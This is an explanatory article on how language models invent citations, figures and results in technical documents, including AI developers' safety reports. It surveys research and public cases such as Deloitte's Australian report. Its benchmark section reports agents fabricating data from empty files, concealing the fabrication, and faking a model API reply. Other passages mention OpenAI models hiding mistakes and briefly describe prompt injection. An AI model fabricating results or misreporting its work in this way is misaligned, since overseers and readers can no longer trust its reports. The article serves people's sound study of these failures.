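# AI-drafted technical documentation and trust in AI developers' safety claims

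## What AI developers' safety documents are, and how a technical document can be wrong

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a document describing how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it added. Customers, regulators and researchers rely on these documents because much of the testing happens inside the company and outsiders often cannot repeat it. People increasingly draft technical documents with the help of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some published reports now contain plausible but false references, test results or product specifications generated by a language model. Researchers call these hallucinations, a term that implies no intent to deceive. This raises the question of how far readers can trust what AI developers write about the safety of their own models.

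### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

The model card is the oldest of these document types. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced it as a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses and its test results, broken down by conditions such as the age, sex or skin type of the people in the data. The paper included sample cards for two single-purpose programs, one that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. General-purpose models do many more jobs, and *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original template has room for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

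Model cards are still common, especially for models that anyone can download, but their quality is uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found technical categories present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often fell below 50%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that existing safety sections frequently consist of a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested for that.

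A system card is a developer's long report on the testing, risks and safeguards of a model at release. System cards have grown quickly. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), by a software tester at Workroom Productions, counts 6 pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, and more than 200 pages in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. By June 2026, the card for the next models in the line had reached 319 pages, according to the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has chapters on weapons-related knowledge, hacking skill, "alignment" (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and ordinary capability scores, along with an assessment by a clinical psychiatrist.

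OpenAI issues such documents for nearly everything it deploys. Its *Deployment safety* page lists cards for an image generator, a voice model and a cybersecurity model, plus addenda for updates between major releases. One card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), hallucinations, mental health conversations and deceptive behavior toward users. Most system cards cover slightly less than their name suggests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) objects that they concentrate on the model and leave out the product around it, such as access controls, logging and rate limits.

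A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for such risks, the company publishes a report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some that only employees use. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether its assessment is adequate. Anthropic may cut sensitive passages from the public version but promises to disclose each cut. It published the first report in February 2026. The second, from August, is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Its most widely reported conclusion, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that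 the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had risen from "very low" to "low".

### Who reads them, and what depends on them

The developer is the first to act on its own findings. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview after its tests showed how good the model was at finding and exploiting security flaws. In more routine cases, the results determine which safeguards a model gets. According to Anthropic's plain-language summaries of its system cards (Anthropic, 2026), the company gave the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 lighter biology safeguards than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 because it judged Haiku less capable of helping someone develop new biological weapons. A serious enough mistake in the evidence for such a judgment would lead a developer to release a model with the wrong safeguards.

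Regulators have started to use the same documents. California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A system card or model card can serve as that report. In Europe, companies can sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on sale, and for their most capable models they generally update it at least every six months. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, or order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

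It is less clear whether customers choose models by their documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. The 2026 study of open-weight cards found essentially no relation between a model's popularity and how thorough its documentation was (one explained less than 1% of the variation in the other). The two results are compatible, since a card might attract some users even if the most popular models don't have the best cards, but they don't suggest that most customers read the cards closely.

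The closest readers are probably outside researchers. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares developers' testing and cites page ranges in their system cards. But even committed readers skip some results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through each major card as it comes out, and in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) he told his readers that he had tried to skip results that looked the way one would expect. That is sensible with documents this long, but it means that readers are most likely to miss a wrong number when it looks normal.

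### What has to be true of one sentence

System cards are full of sentences like "The model refused 98% of harmful requests on test T." At least five things must be true for such a sentence to be sound.

1. Test T exists, and any reference attached to it leads to it.
2. Someone ran T on this model.
3. The 98% in the document matches the 98% in the test records.
4. The setup was fair. The requests were realistic, the grader could tell a refusal from a compliant answer, and the harness (the software, tools and settings with which testers run a model) suited the purpose.
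5. The number supports the conclusion that the developer draws from it.

The result of a safety test can depend heavily on its setup. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests. Anthropic ran each of 61 requests 10 times, so Haiku refused about 514 of 610 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 85.2%, or about six more refusals. A single request that Sonnet usually refused and Haiku usually did not could produce that gap, so the order of the two models on this test means very little. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards in its products, so the 84.3% may understate how often a harmful request would fail in practice. However, 61 fixed requests are a small sample of what a determined attacker might try.

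Most numbers in a system card are self-reported, meaning that the model's developer measured and published them. Readers can look up some of these themselves but often have to trust the developer for the rest. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal test software, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public version of the model does not offer. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

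### The ways it can go wrong

If the sentence about test T cites a work that does not exist, the citation is an invented reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One is to an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a journal, volume and page numbers. The journal is real, but the volume contains no such article. A claim with an invented reference may still be true, so test T may be real, but the reader cannot use the citation to check.

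A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets its authors, title, year or identifier wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking tools, gives as examples of such errors a wrong venue, a wrong year, and an identifier that is invalid or belongs to another work. Language models both invent references and corrupt real ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models invented between 18% and 95% of their references, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. Some of those studies date from 2023, so the top of that range is weak evidence about current models. When the cited work was real, models got the title right most often and the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, least often.

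Researchers distinguish invented references from corrupted ones in different ways. *CiteAudit* labels a citation as hallucinated if two or more of its details are wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, is stricter. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find the work and the entry contains verifiably false information. A reference that only lacks its authors or venue does not count. Two careful audits of the same papers could therefore report quite different rates of hallucination.

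An unsupported citation gives every detail of the cited work correctly, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) includes selective quotation and findings credited to the wrong paper in this category. For example, the paper on test T might exist, but the test might measure how politely a model answers. Someone would have to read the paper to find the problem, since looking up the title would not reveal it.

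A fabricated result is a figure or finding that no measurement produced, as the 98% would be if nobody had run T. Models can fabricate results while they work as well as while they write. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. Nothing links those incidents to an error in an OpenAI safety document.

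An honest error is a mistake in reporting a real measurement, such as typing 98% when the test gave 89%. System cards contain such slips, and developers correct some of them in public. For instance, two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed several charts that had the wrong model's name on them. A typing slip and a fabricated result can look identical to a reader, who would need the test records to tell them apart.

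Selective reporting means publishing true results while leaving out those that would change the reader's conclusion. For example, Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding tasks and 24.4% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic published both figures. Had it published only the first, every number in the document would have been correct, but a customer who wanted the model to operate a computer would have been badly misled. Emphasis can also mislead readers, even when nothing is omitted. Simula complained that the Mythos 5 card placed serious safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline, including outside tests in which the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise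 safety research tasks.

A developer can draw an overconfident conclusion even from complete and accurate results. METR, an independent evaluation group, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support what Anthropic concluded from it.

Fraud means deliberately publishing a false or misleading claim. California's law bars developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement could matter for machine-drafted text. A manager who signs off on a figure that a language model invented may be acting in good faith, but a court might still ask whether it was reasonable not to check the figure.

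| Fault | How a drafting model can cause it | How it arises without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Produces a citation to a work that does not exist | An author makes up a source |
| Corrupted reference | Mixes real and false details | An author mistypes an entry or copies a faulty one |
| Unsupported citation | Attaches a real paper to the wrong claim | An author cites a paper without reading it |
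| Fabricated result | Fills a gap with a likely-looking number | A researcher invents data |
| Honest error | Miscopies a figure from its source material | A person does the same |
| Selective reporting | Drops an adverse result from a summary | A writer or manager leaves it out |
| Overconfident conclusion | Words a weak finding too strongly | A team overrates its own evidence |
| Fraud | Can supply the false text, but the deliberate act is a person's | Someone knowingly publishes a falsehood |

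All of these faults can occur without AI, but a drafting model makes some of them easier to produce, especially invented references and fabricated results, which used to take either dishonesty or great carelessness. Researchers are also studying machine drafting of safety documents. *MetaGAI* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for how well language models write model cards.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an AI-invented reference or result in a leading developer's safety document. The documented faults in these documents are wrong figures, changed scores, omissions and overconfident conclusions, all of which people can produce without AI. Most of the evidence on AI-made faults comes from other technical writing, particularly the reference lists of academic papers, which anyone can check against public databases. The most important claims in a system card can't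 be checked this way, because they are the developer's own measurements and no public database holds them. It is therefore an open question what AI-made faults in other technical writing can tell us about safety documents.

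## How a language model comes to invent a citation, a score or a specification

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and the software around it picks one of the more likely ones. Training adjusts the model until those probabilities roughly match a huge collection of existing text. The model doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool. It produces real and invented titles by the same process, and the output doesn't show which are which.

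References are easy to imitate because they follow a rigid form of surnames, a title, a venue and a year. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes models combining surnames, venues and technical terms common in a field into entries that match no real work. Models invent other facts about publications in the same way. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, all believable for a machine learning researcher and all wrong. DeepSeek also placed the degree at Harvard instead of Carnegie Mellon.

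### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues start from the observation that language models almost never misspell a word but often get birthdays wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples of other words, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can learn one only from text that states it.

Their argument compares two tasks, writing true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

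error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − two correction terms.

The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The second measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and ordinary training reduces it toward zero.

If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. When it is used to judge whether a given date is correct, it then rejects every date, including the right one, so it is wrong on the half of the test items that are true. Doubling that error rate of one half gives 1, which is close to the model's error rate when it names a date for this person, 364 out of 365.

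To estimate how many such people there are, the argument uses a statistical method due to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have appeared exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a simpler version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

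Kalai and colleagues' bound holds for any system fitted to the overall distribution of text, however it produces its words, so they disagree with the common view that next-word prediction is to blame for hallucination. They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound covers only base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

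Much of a reference is arbitrary, like a birthday. Someone who knows the field might guess part of a title, but not the page numbers or the DOI. The test results in a new model's system card are a more extreme case, because nobody had measured them when the developer trained the drafting model. That model can get them only from the files it receives.

### Tests that reward guessing

The later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. In their view, competing on these scores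 leads developers to favor models that guess.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. This is good evidence that accuracy scores can hide frequent invention, but weaker evidence that the scoring causes it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

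The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with exactly a 90% chance of being right then expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as for declining to answer, so it should answer only if its chance is above 90%.

Models from 2026 still varied a lot in how readily they guessed. The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists these rates as 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The developers have since released successors to all three models.

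### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 computer science fields, then searched bibliographic databases and the web for the titles. The models returned about 332,000 usable references, and half of them matched no real work. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and confirmed that 392 matched no real work.

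| Model | Released | References with no match |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | June 2025 | 71.9% |
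| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | April 2025 | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | June 2025 | 94.9% |

Invention rates varied widely between fields. DeepSeek invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 97.2% in digital libraries, a much smaller field. The rate also rose steadily with the publication year given in the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. The real works that the models cited repeatedly were famous ones, such as the paper that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net. These patterns fit the explanation that models invent more when they have rarely seen the relevant facts in training, though the models' training also ended before they could have seen much of the literature from 2025.

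These rates describe models producing bare lists of references with nobody checking them. Only about 1% of the published papers the same team examined contained an invalid reference. The checking software compared only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors counted as valid, and the experiment provides little evidence about corrupted references.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models without search the same 144 academic questions under five sets of instructions, producing 17,443 references. When the instructions asked only for five references, the researchers' software could verify 38.1% of those from Claude Sonnet and 23.5% of those from GPT-4o. When the instructions also required recent publications, usually from a window of about five years, the shares fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. Nearly every reference was dated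 within that window, so a check of the dates alone would have passed them.

Some of the unverified references were real. The software left many of them undecided, and in a hand check of 35 of these, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and the other 15 remained unclear. The effect had the same direction after the researchers redistributed the undecided cases in line with the hand check.

Asking for more references sometimes helped. When Zhao and colleagues requested a survey-style passage with eight references, Claude Sonnet's verified share rose to 47.5%, while the share for Qwen 2.5-14B, a much weaker model on this task, fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. A plausible explanation is that Claude Sonnet had learned enough real works on most topics to fill a longer list, and Qwen had not. The effect seems to depend on whether a request goes beyond the literature that the model has learned well.

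A smaller experiment supports this. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without citation requirements, the systems made unsupported conceptual claims more often. Dropping the requirements may therefore only replace bad references with unsupported claims, which are harder to check. The sample is too small to say much about any one system.

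### What search tools change

A model with web search can look up a work before citing it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, from April 2026, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers. They asked the models for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard reference format. The models used search for 97.4% of the entries.

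Only 1.8% of individual fields were fabricated, but only 83.6% were correct, and only 50.9% of entries had no faults. The most common problem was a missing field. Some entries described the wrong work, with the author, title and venue all wrong, while others had a single incorrect detail, such as a page range.

Search does not fully make up for gaps in what a model has learned. With search, accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%, and much less for authors' names, from 97.3% to 79.8%. Even with search results, a model still composes the entry token by token, and those results often lack page numbers, while authors' names appear throughout them.

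Rao and Callison-Burch had ordinary software fetch the official record, which the model then used to revise its draft. This greatly increased the share of fully correct entries, to 78.3%.

Search can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between the 1.8% and the rates in *GhostCite*, because each prompt behind the 1.8% named a real paper, so the models did not have to make one up. Online search also had no consistent effect when Xu and colleagues turned it on for their open-ended lists.

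Studies also still find invented citations from research agents, which run their own searches and write long reports. According to *Citation theatre*, a teaching module, Rao, Callison-Burch and Eric Wong examined more than 200,000 links cited by such agents and other models in April 2026. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Internet Archive and probably never existed. Links that work can still lead to the wrong evidence. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) measured citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the systems it audited.

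Agents invent figures too. The AI team at Oppo, a phone maker, studied about 1,000 agent reports and found that invented content made up nearly 20% of the errors, according to The Decoder. One report gave an investment fund's annual return over 20 years as exactly 30.2%, a number that is not public.

### Empty tables and missing steps

An agent writing a technical report usually works from files, and sometimes a file is missing or empty. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, built 33 research tasks around such problems and gave them to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM-5 and Kimi 2.5. Of the 231 runs, 15.6% involved clear misconduct such as fabrication, and another 18.6% had lesser faults.

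In one task, Claude had to analyze vibration data from industrial machines, but the data file held nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It then gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

The paper's abstract overgeneralizes when it says that all seven models generated data in the tasks with missing data. The researchers repeated these tasks three times under each of two sets of instructions, and GPT-5.2 never made up data in the repeats. Only one of the three files was empty, and another held a week of real measurements that could support a limited analysis.

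In repeated runs with the empty file under the original instructions, the seven models made up data in 18 of 21 runs and failed to disclose it in 10. Those instructions strongly encouraged this by forbidding "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". When Yang and colleagues removed such passages, the models still made up data in 16 of 21 runs but failed to disclose it in only 2. The pressure to finish seems to affect mainly whether a model discloses the fabrication. But both versions asked for a finished report, so the results don't show how an agent would behave if its instructions plainly allowed it to hand in nothing.

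In the same benchmark, Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook, with some steps marked as not fully written down, into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It invented a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and a solvent, and attributed them to a "literature correlation". In another task, Qwen had to send interview excerpts to a particular Claude model but had no access key. It wrote a fake reply, with a message ID and usage statistics, and reported its analysis as though the call had gone through. Safety testing involves many calls to models, some of which fail, so an agent compiling test results could run into the same situation.

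Disclosure is of limited help because the agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the tables and recommendations unchanged. Anyone who copied a table would lose the warning.

Models can also invent information when an image is missing. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of medical cases after the researchers left out the scans.

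### "Add three sources" and "complete the table"

People who draft technical reports routinely give instructions like these, which set the form of the output but make no allowance for missing material. After two entries in a list of three, the most likely continuation is a third entry, whether or not the model has learned of a third work.

A model told to "add three sources" also has to find works that appear to support a claim the writer has already made. If it can't recall a suitable work, it may invent one or cite a real paper that says something else. The risk should be highest for new and narrow subjects, as the experiment with recent publications suggests, and AI safety testing is both. Sample references in the prompt can increase the risk. In *GhostCite*, every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, and most were pieced together from the example papers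 in the prompt.

Asking a language model to "complete the table" is more dangerous, because a number gives a reviewer less to check. Suppose a table gives refusal rates of 97%, 98% and 96% for three models and has an empty cell for a fourth. The language model will most likely fill it with about 97%. A reviewer would also expect that number, so it attracts no attention.

A drafter can reduce the risk by telling the model to write "not measured" in any cell without a source file, or to return fewer than three references if that is all it finds. Judging by the empty-file runs, this may improve disclosure more than it reduces invention. For numbers, it is safer to have ordinary software copy each result from the test records into the table and have the model write only the text around it, following the approach that worked for references.

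## Documented cases in consultancy, government, model catalogues and security audits

The best-documented case of invented references in a paid report is Deloitte's review of an Australian IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy in December 2024. The problem began when Deloitte's staff gave a language model their source list and draft citations and told it to complete the citations in the required style. The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books that do not exist.

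### Deloitte and the Australian government

Christopher Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and told the *Australian Financial Review*. On August 22, a journalist asked the government about four of the references, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released.

Two of the references were to books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them on five separate pages. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, so the false entries resembled her work. A third reference, to a law journal article by Carolyn Adams, also appeared to be invented. The fourth gave the right author, journal, volume and issue for an article by Terry Carney, but the wrong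 title. The report used it to support a point about modular software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

Besides the problems in its reference list, the document contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

In a letter to the Department of Finance on September 2, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist, which ran on the OpenAI models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for two "publishing related tasks". These were completing and formatting the citations, and shortening an existing summary of a Federal Court case. Staff were not asking the model for new facts in either task, which may be why the tasks seemed safe.

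Deloitte attributed the errors to the tools, but it did not explain why a model that had the complete source list cited nonexistent books. Some of the draft citations may have had gaps that the model filled with plausible details. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than two years old by then, so the staff may have used a much weaker model than they needed to.

Deloitte gave two different accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it said that the team had been trained to check AI output against source materials, and that a review had corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology to the employment department on October 14, however, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which suggests that the proper check never took place.

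Deloitte and the employment department also disagreed about disclosure. The department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code, but not to the use of AI for the two publishing tasks. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the client knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and had never mentioned AI as the cause. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. When Deloitte delivered a corrected report on September 26, its list of changes included a new disclosure about the code analysis but none about the citations.

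Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. The newspaper story *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reported that the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and that the Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. In December 2025, the government was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers.

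Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may well be true, since the review also drew on an analysis of government software. But readers could check only the references themselves. They had to trust Deloitte on the software analysis, which was more important, because the public could not repeat it.

The Deloitte case has the clearest evidence of AI use in this group. Deloitte named the tools and the tasks in writing and confirmed that the tools had produced the faulty citations.

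### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG, another of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, has made no comparable admission. In October 2025, it published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an analysis of the report's 45 citations published by the software company GPTZero on June 12, 2026, found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 loosely matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

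Most of these faults are corrupted references. For example, KPMG cited a page by the carmaker Škoda as "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT". The closest real page is titled "Škoda's voice assistant Laura now enhanced with ChatGPT capabilities". A patient reader could find that page, and it supports what KPMG wrote.

Many of the other sources do not support the claims they are cited for. GPTZero matched 33 sources to a real page and judged that 12 supported KPMG's case study, seven supported it in part and 14 did not. For its article *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, the Financial Times checked several of the claims with the organizations concerned. The table below compares four claims with the sources that KPMG appears to have used.

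| Organization | What KPMG wrote | What the source covers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbund, an Austrian electricity company | AI agents analyze data in real time for an energy service | An investment by Verbund's venture capital unit in a Swedish startup |
| JR East, a Japanese railway | AI agents recommend journeys and predict disruptions | The railway joining a transport alliance in 2019, with no mention of AI |
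| NHS Greater Manchester, a public health body | AI agents predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals | A tool to speed up lung cancer diagnosis |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | AI agents work across investment advice, risk management and compliance | The bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, with no description of agents |

UBS called KPMG's claim "factually incorrect". The Swiss railways called a similar claim about them "not accurate", and Transport for London called another "misleading". One source, about the Dutch telecom company KPN, does mention agents, but these are human agents.

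The UBS citation had the correct title, and GPTZero counted it among the five accurate ones, even though the claim attached to it was false.

GPTZero infers the use of AI from the pattern of errors. It argues that a person would not consistently paraphrase titles or put a topic where the author's name belongs. Four of the five accurate citations appear in a run of nine entries with a different format, so GPTZero suspects that a better tool or a human editor produced those entries. Its AI-detection software also rated several of the case studies as likely machine-written.

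GPTZero sells both the detector and the reference checker, so it gains from finding such cases. The *Financial Times* independently confirmed that claims were wrong, but this doesn't establish how the errors arose. Marketing writers can exaggerate what AI does without using a language model, but that doesn't explain the garbled titles as well, so AI use seems likely. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes both the system and the extent of its involvement as "unconfirmed".

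A KPMG spokesman told the *Financial Times* that the firm expected staff to have people validate content, and that it had removed the report from websites while it investigated. KPMG had published the report to promote its services, so there was no client to refund. But industry publications and a major Czech newspaper had already repeated the report's claims, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it.

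In the report, KPMG cited its own research for the finding that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, but this figure remains unexplained. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71% for what looks like the same question, and the previous year's survey gave 64%. The 55% could come from a different KPMG study, or it could be mistaken or invented.

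### Government reports and policies

Broken links made researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, suspicious of two reports from October and November 2025 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. ENISA admitted using AI but said it played only a small role.

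Dead links are common because organizations move and delete web pages, but one of these was suspicious for another reason. It supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, and its address contained the name "APT29". Other companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, so the address looked like a guess.

ENISA told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that human errors had occurred and that AI had made "minor editorial revisions". Light editing should not change where a link leads, so either the AI did more than the agency intended or nobody compared the edited text with the original. The agency corrected the references, but the change log in the corrected report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), does not explain why they needed correcting. Its two entries, from December 2025 and January 2026, are both just "References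 edited".

A similar mistake had a more serious consequence in South Africa, where the government withdrew a draft national policy on AI. The Cabinet had approved the draft on March 25, 2026, and the government published it for comment in April. The news site News24 then found that some of its academic sources were fictitious. According to the SA Accounting Academy's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026), at least six of the 67 citations were fabricated.

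The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy within weeks. *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (Peyton, 2026) reports that he called unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation". His department later referred more firmly to an "irresponsible use of AI tools", in a statement quoted in BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*. It suspended two officials while it investigated. AI use is therefore well established, although the department has not explained it in as much detail as Deloitte did.

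Malatsi admitted that internal checks had missed the false references and that nobody had disclosed using AI to compile them, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). The faulty citations, about 9% of the list, led to the withdrawal of the whole draft policy. The government appointed a seven-member panel to review the document and replace them. It planned a new public comment round for January 2027, about nine months after the first draft appeared.

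The US government released its *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health in May 2025. Soon afterwards, the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The *Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. The markers are unusually direct evidence that someone used an OpenAI tool to find or format sources, though they don't show how much of the report the tool wrote. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, attributed the errors to "formatting issues", and the government issued a corrected version.

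### Invented specifications and results

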